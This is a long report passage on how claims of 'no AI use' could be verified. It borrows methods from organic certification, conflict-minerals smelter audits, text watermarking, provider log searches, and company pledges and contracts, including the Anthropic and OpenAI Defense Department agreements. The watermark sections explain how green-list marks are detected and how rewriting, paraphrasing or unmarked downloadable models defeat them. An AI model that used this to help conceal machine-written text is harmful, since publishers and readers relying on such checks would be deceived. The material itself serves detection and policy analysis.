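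USDA guards against lenient certifiers mainly through accreditation. It checks a certifier's expertise and staff before letting it certify anyone, and audits its work afterwards. If USDA finds a violation, it sends a written notice with a deadline, and it can suspend or revoke the accreditation of a certifier that doesn't comply. In 2021, USDA also announced that it would no longer recognise certifiers accredited by an Indian government agency, because USDA's audits kept finding weaknesses there. Farms and businesses in India had 18 months to find a certifier that USDA itself had accredited, and the number certified fell from 4,023 to 1,471. Some may have left because of the cost or trouble, but USDA thinks the drop may indicate how many had been breaking the rules.

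Gujarat had similar safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report. They still missed about two thirds of violations when the plants hired them, and American organic farmers also choose and pay their certifiers. Accreditation probably works better if the overseer repeats part of the certifier's work, as the engineering colleges did, instead of only reviewing its paperwork.

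### What would carry over to AI

Any lesson for claims of no AI use is an inference, because USDA wrote its rules for organic products and the Gujarat auditors were measuring smoke and waste water. Several of the methods still seem to transfer fairly well to companies. A translation agency that promises human translation could submit a written plan listing its permitted software. An inspector could then check its invoices and software accounts, much as an organic inspector looks for fertiliser purchases. This would reveal a company subscription to a chatbot, but not an employee's private account.

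Staff interviews could fill part of that gap. A company that secretly uses AI for most of its work has to involve many employees, and it can't be sure that all of them will lie to an inspector. Interviewing them separately and confidentially would make a coordinated lie harder. Interviews would help little in checking a novelist who works alone.

Comparing output with hours worked would be the closest equivalent of a yield analysis. If the agency has ten translators who each translate about 2,500 words a day for 220 days, it can produce about 5.5 million words a year. If it invoices clients for 9 million, the other 3.5 million came from freelancers, extraordinary effort or a machine, and the inspector can ask for the freelancers' invoices. The same reasoning would apply to Coral Hart, who produced more than 200 novels in a year with AI. The comparison would not show whether AI was used by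 an author who publishes one novel a year, or by a translator who finishes a normal day's work early.

The Gujarat reforms may transfer best, because they concern the auditor rather than what is audited. A writers' association could collect fees into a common fund, assign examiners at random, and have a second examiner repeat one review in five. Services that sell a seal directly to the authors they judge have the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had.

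Other parts of the organic model depend on the nature of farming. Fertiliser has to be bought, delivered, stored and spread in the open, so its use is easier to detect than that of a chatbot, which can be free and answer in seconds. Four hours' notice of an inspection is too short for a farmer to replace a field of corn, but long enough for someone using AI to close the browser window. Large-scale fraud with bought-in grain can also be noticed because the farm sells more than its land could grow, whereas using AI need not increase output.

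AI also doesn't necessarily leave a residue. An inspector who arrived unannounced at the home of the hypothetical novelist with the borrowed plot would find a person typing, no suspicious invoices and a normal year's output. The best remaining evidence would be the chatbot conversation, which the novelist could have deleted.

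## Tracing AI through its suppliers, as with conflict minerals

American law on conflict minerals relies on tracing metals through suppliers, because a phone maker cannot tell by examining a phone whether the tin in it helped to fund a militia. Auditors concentrate on smelters, the relatively few firms that turn ore into metal. AI use could be traced through a similarly small group, the companies that run the most popular models. If a novelist deletes a conversation with a chatbot, the company that runs it may still have a copy.

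### What section 1502 requires

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have long raised money from mines, for instance by charging miners for access. In section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress tried to reduce that income by requiring companies to disclose where they get four metals, though it did not ban buying them from the DRC. Tantalum is used in components that store energy in phones and computers, tin in solder, tungsten in drill bits and cutting tools, and gold in jewellery and electronics.

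The US conflict minerals rule covers companies that file reports with the stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to work or to be made. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out what such a company must do. It first makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by asking its suppliers whether the metal may have come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries. If the metal may have come from there and may not be recycled, the company must carry out due diligence. This means tracing the metal's source and chain of custody (the documented sequence of its holders) and finding out whether it benefited armed groups. The company reports to the SEC every year on Form SD, and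 adds a fuller conflict minerals report if it still has reason to believe that the metal came from the region.

### Why auditors go to the smelter

A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, and some electronic components go back and forth between factories several times. GAO estimates that 95% of the companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers. Of those, 42% reported that some suppliers had not replied. Suppliers that reply sometimes describe everything they sell instead of the parts the company bought.

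Smelters are easier to deal with because there are far fewer of them. They are also the last firms to handle the ore before it becomes metal, after which tin from one mine looks like tin from any other. According to slides from the Responsible Minerals Initiative (2026), an industry body that audits smelters, manufacturers' combined buying power gives them influence over smelters but less over firms further up the supply chain. The Initiative publishes a list of smelters that meet its standard, and manufacturers compare it with the names their suppliers give them.

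The smelter in turn needs to know which mine its ore came from. Much of the tin, tantalum and tungsten ore in the region travels in tagged bags. ITSCI's *Traceability* describes the most widely used scheme, the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative. Government agents tag the bags at registered mines and send the details to a data centre. When the bags reach the smelter, ITSCI compares the two sets of records and looks for anomalies. At one mine near Rubaya that used a rival scheme, an agent scanned a barcode and uploaded each bag's weight, the time of tagging and the tagger's identity, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC* (2019).

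Anyone with spare tags can make smuggled ore look legitimate. ITSCI allocates tags by each mine's estimated production and acknowledges allegations that people have misused and sold them. It has therefore introduced lockboxes with several keys, held by different people, so that nobody controls the tags alone (ITSCI, 2022).

### The steps of a smelter audit

The Responsible Minerals Initiative divides an audit under its Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP) into three phases. In the first, which takes two to three weeks, the smelter signs agreements on auditing and confidentiality, fills in a checklist and begins a list of its transactions. The second takes 15 to 45 days. The smelter sends the auditor the finished list at least 14 days before the visit, and the auditor chooses a sample from it. The smelter learns half of the sample in advance, so it can collect the documents, and the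 other half only when the auditor arrives. During one to five days on site, the auditor tours the plant, interviews employees and examines the records. If the auditor finds problems, the smelter has up to 90 days in a third phase to correct them.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMAP Tin and Tantalum Standard* (2017) requires the smelter to identify its suppliers, check that their documents agree with one another, and judge whether the ore could plausibly have come from the declared source. Ore is a red flag if it comes from a country with few known reserves or one through which smugglers are known to move minerals. The smelter must also do a mass balance like the one for organic grain. After an allowance for estimated losses, the expected and actual closing stock may differ by up to 10% of the metal processed. A smelter that processes 5,000 tonnes a year could be almost 500 tonnes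 out and stay within the margin. Recycled metal, and stock that the smelter has held for more than three years, need no proof of origin.

Smelters volunteer for the audit and pay for it, which creates the same conflict of interest as in organic certification. According to the standard, the audit assesses how the smelter manages its purchases and does not "determine that material at the auditee is conflict-free". A manufacturer that buys only from listed smelters does not automatically comply with the SEC's rule, and the European Commission (2025) takes the same view of importers under the EU's minerals law.

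### What companies could determine

In 2023, 1,017 companies filed disclosures. GAO examined a random sample of 100, so its estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. Of the companies that made a first inquiry, 47% thought afterward that their metals might have come from the region, 15% had concluded that they did not, and 33% could not tell.

Of the companies that carried out due diligence, 62% still could not determine whether their metals came from the region, 33% concluded that they might have, and none could rule it out. Only 15% said they could determine whether the metals had financed armed groups, and all of them said the metals had not. However, the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups at 29% of them, so the companies' answers are not good evidence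 that the trade is clean. A company that discovered a link to armed groups would have good reason to change suppliers before filing, or to investigate less closely.

### The "undeterminable" category and the court ruling

The SEC's original rule gave companies set phrases to describe their products. A product was "DRC conflict free" if its metals had not financed armed groups in the region. If the company could not say that, it had to report that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, a company that had investigated without reaching an answer could instead call the product "DRC conflict undeterminable", which let it avoid making a claim it couldn't support or seeming to admit that its metals had financed armed groups.

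In April 2014, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but struck down the requirement that companies state, to the SEC and on their own websites, that a product had not been found to be conflict free. It held that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court considered the statement a moral judgement about responsibility for a war, and suggested that the government could publish its own list instead.

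SEC staff then told companies that they did not have to use any of the three phrases, and that they needed an independent audit only if they called a product "DRC conflict free". In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the description of their due diligence. The guidance does not bind the SEC itself, but Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that it still applied to this year's filings.

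None of the 100 companies in GAO's sample called its products conflict free, and only seven of all 1,017 companies filed an independent audit. By contrast, authors have put the Human Authored label, which requires no audit, on thousands of books. Part of the difference must be that a novelist knows more about how a novel was written than a phone maker knows about where its tin came from. Still, companies evidently become more cautious about making the strongest claim when it is the one they have to prove.

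An "undeterminable" category would suit a publisher whose freelance editor doesn't know what the editing software does. A law forcing the publisher to print "not found to be free of AI" on the cover would probably face the same objection in an American court that the minerals label did.

### Smuggled ore in tagged bags

*The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), an investigation by the campaigning organisation Global Witness, compared how much ore was tagged in parts of eastern Congo with how much the approved mines there produced. Around Nzibira, agents tagged nearly 83 tonnes of ore in the first quarter of 2021, but the approved mines produced less than 20% of that. At nearby Lubuhu, agents tagged about 15 times as much tin ore as the two approved mines produced. Traders, miners and officials said that most of the ore tagged around Nzibira came from unapproved mines, including some under militia control.

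The tags were genuine, like the signatures on the false Nikon photographs. An official at one site told Global Witness that he did not need to know where ore came from to tag it. Levies on tagged ore also provide much of ITSCI's funding, so the scheme earns less if its agents refuse to tag a bag. ITSCI denies having a conflict of interest and disputes the figures. The figures depend on uncertain estimates of what small mines produce, but only a very large error could explain a fifteenfold difference.

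Smelter audits could miss the problem because smelters and their auditors often relied on ITSCI. Global Witness concluded that two major smelters on the Responsible Minerals Initiative's list had probably bought conflict minerals. United Nations investigators cited by GAO reported that checks on tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province by December 2023.

### What happened to the violence

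GAO compared violence in the parts of eastern Congo that the law was likely to affect most with violence in other parts, from 2004 to 2022, and found no reduction due to the law. In the most affected territories with small gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43 to 95% from its earlier average. The Congolese president had also banned mining in three eastern provinces for about six months from September 2010, and GAO used that ban to help define the most affected territories, so the effects of the law and the ban are hard to separate. The SEC disputed some of the findings, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change them.

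Other economists have reached similar conclusions. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) found that the law increased looting of civilians in its first years. Jeffrey Bloem (2023) found that conflict became roughly twice as likely up to 2016, and that tin, tantalum and tungsten mines employed 42 to 51% fewer workers. Armed groups may have found out-of-work miners easier to recruit.

The gold mines probably suffered because gold is hard to trace. It is valuable in small quantities, easy to melt and mostly sold to jewellery markets outside the SEC's reach. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that after companies began filing reports, conflict became less likely around the average tin, tantalum or tungsten site and more likely around the average gold site. If they are right, tracing partly worked for the metals it covered well, but armed groups moved to gold, where coverage was poor.

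In early 2025, M23, a rebel group that UN investigators say has Rwanda's support, captured Goma and Bukavu, the capitals of North and South Kivu. Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington that June. In a letter of 2 June 2026, the Republican chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, urged President Trump to end, revise or waive the disclosure rule (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). They write that companies have spent an estimated $709 million on compliance, and that many have left the region, producing a market that is "Africa-free" instead of conflict-free. GAO's findings support their claim that the rule has not brought peace. That doesn't mean repeal would, because armed groups also live off roadblocks, timber and ransom, and experts told GAO that they wouldn't expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence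 much.

### Model providers in the smelter's place

Most chatbot users send text to a company's servers, which return the answer. Grammar checkers and translation tools may pass sentences to the same models under another brand name. The freelance editor in the novel example might not know which model, if any, changed the manuscript, but the software's maker would. A publisher could therefore borrow the steps of section 1502 by listing everyone who worked on the book, asking what software they used, and checking any doubtful answers with the company that runs the model. AI use also passes through a small number of cloud companies, which host models that other firms have developed.

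A smelter has to find out where its ore came from, which may be a remote mine in a war zone. An AI provider has an easier job in this respect, because it only has to recognise text that its own computers produced. It can do this by marking the text or keeping a copy.

An auditor could test either method much as they would test a smelter's records. To check the marks, the auditor would generate text through ordinary accounts, without telling the provider which ones. To check the copies, the auditor could do a mass balance, comparing the amount of text kept with the amount billed, since providers charge many customers by the amount of text generated. If a provider billed for 10 billion words and kept copies of 9.2 billion, a search that found nothing would leave 8% of the billed text unexamined.

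### How a text watermark works

A watermark in text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before each word, the model gives every possible next word a score. The provider's software then uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and it repeats this division for each new word. The same key and previous word always produce the same lists. The software adds a small bonus to the scores of the green words, and the model chooses the next word as usual.

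If several words would fit, the model now chooses a green one more often. If only one makes sense, the model will almost always use it even if it is red, so the text stays readable. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the method is the same.)

To test a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green words. If each list has half of the vocabulary, unmarked text should be about half green. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

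z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here G is the number of green words and T is the total. The numerator is the surplus of green words, and the denominator is how much the count normally varies by chance. If the bonus makes 70% of a model's words green, a marked text of 200 words would have about 140 green words instead of 100, so z would be 40/7.07, or about 5.7. An unmarked text would reach that score about once in 130 million tests. This assumes that the words are independent trials, so a careful tester counts a repeated pair of words only once.

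As with ICML's hidden phrases, an author's natural style has very little effect on these odds. But each provider has its own key, so a full check requires a test for each. If each test flagged one honest text in a million, tests for 50 providers would together flag about one in 20,000.

### Searching a provider's past outputs

A provider that keeps its outputs can check a manuscript against them without having to mark them. It divides each output into short overlapping runs of, say, ten words, hashes each run, and stores the hashes with the date. When a publisher submits a manuscript, the provider hashes it the same way and looks for matches, ignoring common phrases and famous quotations. Two identical pages are almost certainly not a coincidence, though a single shared run might be.

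Changing one word in every ten would defeat an exact search, so a provider could also search by meaning. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this on a database of 15 million outputs in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023). The search found 80 to 97% of the passages that software had reworded and wrongly matched 1% of human passages. That error rate is too high for an accusation based on one passage, and a larger database could produce more false matches. But the search is accurate enough for an investigator to use in choosing which conversations to examine.

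Logs can also show whether the author or the AI supplied a passage first, which watermarks can't. If an author pastes in a finished chapter and asks for corrections, the provider's output will match the published book almost completely, but the log would show that the text came from the author. Only outputs from before the author delivered the manuscript should count, because an accuser could create a match by pasting a published novel into a chatbot and asking for it back.

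### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated them. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). It is too soon after the second deadline to tell how well providers are complying. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*.

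The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026, and providers who sign it can use it to show that they comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), robust ways of marking text remain limited, and the Commission's final guidelines don't fully resolve this problem. Cost alone does not excuse a provider, but national authorities will decide how strictly to apply the rules at first.

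Publishers have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless an exception for editorial control applies. A novel would not normally count as such text, so its readers might see no label even if the provider had marked the words. Article 50(2) also exempts systems from the marking requirement if they assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The corrections in the novel example might therefore need no mark, although they make the claim of no AI use false.

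### What a missing mark is worth

A missing mark supports a claim of no AI use only to the extent that the models available to the author mark their output. The detection rate is d = c × r, the formula given earlier for process records, where c is the share of dishonest claimants who used a model that marks its output and r is the share of marked texts that the test recognises.

Suppose, as in earlier examples, that 80% of claimants are honest and the test flags none of them. The table's figures are for a test that detects 90% of marked texts.

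| Dishonest claimants who used an unmarked model | Detection rate | Probability that a claim is true if no mark is found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.98 |
| 30% | 63% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.81 |

If 30% of dishonest claimants use unmarked models, even a perfect test would raise the probability only to 0.93. Perhaps only a tenth of the public uses unmarked models, but the share among dishonest claimants is likely to be higher, because someone who plans to lie about using AI has a reason to choose one. Dishonest claimants could turn to unmarked models as the armed groups turned to gold. If most of them do, the result is close to the last row, and the check adds almost nothing to the publisher's initial 0.80.

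The same formula applies to log searches, with c as the share of dishonest claimants whose provider kept a copy. The formula also means marks are more useful against careless violations than planned ones, because an editor who doesn't know that a grammar tool contains a language model has no reason to avoid a marked tool.

### Downloadable models and edited text

Some developers let anyone download a model and run it on their own computer. No provider then keeps a log, and users who control the software can switch off a watermark that it adds to the scores. Developers could instead train the model itself to favour green words. Chenchen Gu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that models can learn to do this, but further training on ordinary text can undo it. Making cloud companies responsible for the models that customers run on rented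 machines might help with large models, as might controlling chips and data centres, but neither would cover a small model on a novelist's laptop.

Editing weakens a watermark gradually. If a person rewrites a marked passage until only 40% of the original word pairs survive, the share of green words drops from 70% to 58%. In a 200-word passage, that is 116 green words, and unmarked text would reach that count about one time in 70. In 2,000 words with the same share, z would be about 7.2, which chance could not plausibly explain. A watermark can therefore remain detectable in a long text after a lot of rewriting, but not after a complete rewrite by a person or an unmarked model.

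Light polishing leaves a much weaker trace. Suppose a marked grammar checker chose 2,000 of the example novel's 100,000 words, and 70% of those were green. The whole book would have about 50,400 green words instead of 50,000. Chance alone would produce a count that high in about one of every 175 novels written without AI. Real grammar corrections would leave even less of a trace, because the checker can rarely choose between several correct words. The borrowed plot would leave no trace.

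### The privacy cost of searching logs

People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal disputes and unpublished work. If a provider keeps every conversation so that publishers can check novels for AI-generated text, hackers, employees and courts may gain access to this information. The harm would fall mainly on people who have never claimed to avoid AI.

Storing hashes instead of text reduces the risk, because nobody can read the text from a hash. But someone who suspects that a colleague asked a chatbot to write a particular sentence could still submit the sentence and see whether it matches. A provider can make this harder by accepting only long texts from approved examiners, limiting the number of searches and reporting only how much of a text matched. Some smelter audit programmes already make a similar compromise, telling manufacturers only whether a source is high-risk or low-risk, because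 smelters regard the countries they buy from as commercially sensitive.

Deleting the hashes after a fixed period would protect users further, but a novel can take years to write. If the provider deletes them after six months and the novelist worked steadily on the book for two years, a search at delivery would cover only the last quarter of the work. Watermarks avoid this problem because the evidence stays in the text and the provider doesn't need to store anyone's conversations.

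As a narrower alternative, an author accused of using AI could authorise a provider to search their account and tell the publisher whether it contained any work on the book. The search could even find the borrowed plot, if the author had not deleted the conversation. It would not find a second account, and an author who had never used the service would have nothing to authorise. Publishers would also have to avoid treating a refusal as a confession, since an honest author may want to keep medical or family matters in the same account private.

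## Company pledges and contracts not to use AI

A company that promises not to use AI also makes that promise on behalf of employees and suppliers whose work it may never see. But it keeps contracts, invoices and software accounts that few novelists have, so an investigator with the right to see them has more to examine. The company's exact promise determines where the evidence is.

| Promise | Who holds the evidence | Who can demand it |
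|---|---|---|
| AI will not make a product or advertisement | The company, its advertising agency and their freelancers | Regulators and courts, and the company itself if its contracts allow |
| AI will not decide about people | The employer and the firm that supplies its software | Regulators and courts |
| A customer will not put a model to a forbidden use | The customer, and the provider if it runs the model | Whoever the contract names |

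### Dove's promise about women

In April 2024, the skincare brand Dove promised to keep AI-generated women out of its advertising. Unilever, which owns Dove, describes this in *20 years on* as a commitment "to never use AI to represent real women in its ads". PetaPixel's *Dove Says It’ll Never Use AI on Women in Its Advertisements* (2024) begins by reporting that Dove will never use AI in its ads at all, but then quotes a pledge never to use it "to create or distort women's images". The Conversation describes a ban on AI-generated images of people.

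If Dove's agency photographed a woman, then used AI to replace the street behind her and add a man at her side, the picture would not break the pledge that PetaPixel quotes, because AI neither created nor distorted the woman. It would break the promise as PetaPixel's opening describes it, and the added man would break The Conversation's version. NewBeauty notes that Dove and Unilever still use AI to analyse customers' data and develop bespoke formulas. Another Unilever brand, Dermalogica, has used a virtual human model in staff training. These uses don't contradict the pledge, but a shopper who remembers only "no AI" might think they do.

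The narrow wording makes the pledge easier to check because Dove can replace part of the negative claim with a positive one, that a particular woman posed for a particular photographer on a certain day. Her account, her contract and the camera's original files can confirm this. An examiner could then compare those files with the published picture to see whether anyone had changed her face or body, but could not always tell whether the retoucher used AI.

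Dove's agency, photographers and retouchers probably hold most of these files. Dove can insist on seeing them only if its contracts give it that right, and a shopper has no general right to see them.

### How the law treats a false pledge

American and British advertising rules make the advertiser responsible for the evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims that matter to buyers, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. The British advertising code requires advertisers to have documentary evidence before they publish a claim. A company that advertises a product as "made without AI" and has kept no records could therefore lose a case even if nobody proves that it used AI.

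A pledge not to use AI in future advertisements can't be checked when it is made, because the advertisements don't exist yet. The FTC has treated broken promises in companies' privacy policies as deception, and it could treat a broken AI pledge the same way. It would need evidence of the breach, which it could seek by demanding the company's documents. A competitor that sues for false advertising can also obtain internal documents through the court. Shoppers may find it harder to win compensation, since they would usually have to show that the pledge affected what they bought or paid, and a product such as soap works equally well whether or not AI was used to advertise it.

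The FTC's penalties are weaker than its investigative powers. When a company first violates the FTC's general ban on deception, the usual result is an order to stop, and large fines become likely only if the company breaks that order. Embarrassment may hurt a well-known brand more than the penalty does.

Regulators also have a precedent for deciding how much AI use a "no AI" claim can allow. The FTC's guides on environmental marketing let a seller call a product "free of" a substance that is present in trace amounts, provided that the seller did not add it intentionally and the trace does not cause the harm buyers associate with the substance. A similar rule could allow a "no AI" claim from an agency whose email program checks spelling, but not from one that used AI to generate a face.

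A New York State law signed in December 2025 requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" (computer-generated people) in their advertisements. It applies only to advertisers who actually know that an advertisement contains one. This is fair to companies whose agencies deceive them, but it also gives companies a reason not to ask their agencies whether a performer is synthetic.

### Silence under New York City's hiring law

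Employers can imply that they don't use AI by saying nothing. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. Employers that don't use such a tool have none of these duties, so an employer with no audit summary on its website is in effect telling applicants that it uses no tool the law covers.

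*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what outsiders can infer when an employer discloses nothing. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These numbers could mean that few employers used the tools or that many ignored the law. Some employers may also have posted their audits somewhere hard to find, sent their notices by email, or not yet found an auditor. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can find examples of compliance but cannot establish that any other employer broke the law.

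A short calculation shows how little the missing audits reveal. Let u be the share of employers that use a covered tool, and let s be the share of all employers that post an audit. If only employers with a covered tool post one, the probability that a silent employer uses such a tool is

P(uses a tool, given silence) = (u − s) / (1 − s)

In the study, 18 of 391 employers had complied (s = 4.6%). If 5% of employers used covered tools, 92% of those users had complied, and a silent employer had less than a 1% chance of using one. If 50% used them, only 9% of those users had complied, and a silent employer had a 48% chance of using one. The students' results fit both situations equally well.

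The definition of a covered tool makes it especially hard to estimate u. The law covers software that will "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same software and base their decisions on its score and an interview. If one gives the score 51% of the weight and the other gives it 49%, only the first needs an audit. Applicants can't see those weights, and the employer may never have written them down.

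Even an employer that knows the law applies may prefer to post nothing. *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and notes that discrimination lawsuits can cost much more. The researchers say in Consumer Reports' *New Research* that a lawyer may therefore advise a client that publishing an unfavourable audit is riskier than breaking the law. This would help to explain why nearly all the published audits had good results. In most of them, the less-favoured group's selection rate was more than 80% of the most-favoured group's, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found a larger set of 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months, but employers chose whether to publish those too, so unfavourable results may be missing.

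The city could have learned more than the students, because it can question employers. The agency in charge, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, testified that it had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and received no new resources for the job. It relied mainly on complaints, although applicants rarely know what software employers used to assess them. When state auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the agency.

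The state auditors also repeated the agency's review of 32 published bias audits. The agency had identified one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the agency identified, the agency had caught about 6% of them. These were easy cases to check, because the employers had already admitted using a tool and published a document to examine.

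After the state's report in December 2025, the agency agreed to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. That should help with null compliance, because an employer that posts nothing would have to explain why. The agency now has more money and staff, and its commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, and an inspector could compare such a list with invoices.

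The city has had a similar problem with its own agencies. A state audit criticised it for relying on them to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The record number could reflect better reporting, more use of AI or both.

Compliance is also hard to verify when a rule requires a human decision. In autumn 2026, California enacted a law that bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers (Dent, 2026, *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*). A manager's signature on a dismissal shows that a person took part, but the manager may have only accepted the software's recommendation. Records of how often managers disagreed with the software would be better evidence. If a manager approved all 400 of its recommendations, some after only a few seconds, it would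 be hard to argue that the manager had made the decisions.

### The layoff form

Since March 2025, New York State's mass layoff notice form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers in nearly a year, covering almost 28,300 workers, and found none that gave AI as a reason. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reports that no notice has cited AI.

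The sampling formula suggests that this result would be surprising if AI layoffs were at all common and employers reported them. If each of the 162 employers had only a 2% chance of having such layoffs, and all answered accurately, the chance of no ticks would be about 4%. Giella quotes figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that employers nationally have cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026, or 21% of the total. These figures are not directly comparable with New York's, because they count jobs rather than employers and cover a different period. Companies may also exaggerate AI's role in public to impress investors. Still, AI probably contributed to some of New York's layoffs.

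An employer can leave the box unticked without lying. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that the state added the question without changing the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer it. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, and whether the question covers a contributing cause or only the sole cause. For example, an employer that cut 50 jobs after losing a contract, and expects software to do some of the work from now on, could leave the box empty in good faith.

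California has enacted a similar disclosure requirement, which takes effect in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that the governor signed the law on 30 September 2026 and that the existing penalties for faulty notices stay the same. In New York, a bill awaiting the governor's signature in August would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

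Another New York proposal would make the answers easier to check. It would require employers to describe the tasks they plan to automate and name the supplier of the AI system, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. An investigator could ask the supplier when the employer bought the system and for what purpose. But the proposal covers only employers that admit to automation, so the state would still need to examine the internal plans of some that don't.

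### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A company that sells access to an AI model can forbid some uses of the model, but the customer usually knows much more about how it is used than the seller does. This became a public issue in early 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified work and wanted its contract to keep excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. The department wanted permission for every lawful use.

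Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department answered that it had no interest in either use, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate its operational decisions. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the department would treat the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

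The dispute was mainly about who sets the limits, but compliance with them was also hard to check. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public-sector business, wrote in a court filing that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model running in the department's classified systems. He was answering the government's fear that Anthropic might interfere with operations. If he was right, Anthropic also had no technical means of discovering a breach of the two exclusions, and would have had to rely on the department's word or on someone reporting the breach.

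The department's answer was to rely on existing law and internal oversight. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CBS News that at some level people had to trust the military to do the right thing. Lawyers, inspectors and congressional committees oversee the department, which is more supervision than most customers have, but they check whether a use is legal. Anthropic's exclusions would have mattered most for legal uses the company objected to.

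OpenAI also reached an agreement with the department that same week. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists similar limits and gives more detail on how OpenAI will check them. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software and involves employees with security clearance in the work. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the limits, partly with classifiers that screen how people use the models.

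This makes compliance easier to check than a written promise does, but the purpose of a request isn't always clear. If an analyst asks a model to find patterns in 10,000 location records, the classifier may not be able to distinguish foreign soldiers from American protesters. OpenAI published only extracts from the contract, so outsiders can't assess how much the company's employees see or what they may do about a violation.

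The department also has good reasons to limit such access. Every additional person who can read classified requests could leak them, and commanders do not want a supplier to be able to cut off a system during an operation. A cleared auditor who works for neither side could reduce both risks by reading a sample of them and telling the supplier only whether the requests complied with the contract.

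### What a company knows about its own staff

Executives may sincerely promise that their company doesn't use AI and still be wrong about what their employees do. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey 48,340 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, a Gillespie finding that Kim and colleagues cite in their study of the ICML reviewers. In the answers about work, 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

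Not all of the 48,340 people surveyed were employees, and the figures do not measure how often people broke the rules. Some employees may have hidden AI use that their employer would have allowed. The survey also depends on people admitting to misconduct, so the true share could be higher. Still, a manager who asks staff whether they use AI should expect some false answers. Kim and colleagues also mention research in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their employer had approved and disagreed about what the rules required. They also mention an argument that bans mainly encourage people to hide what they do.

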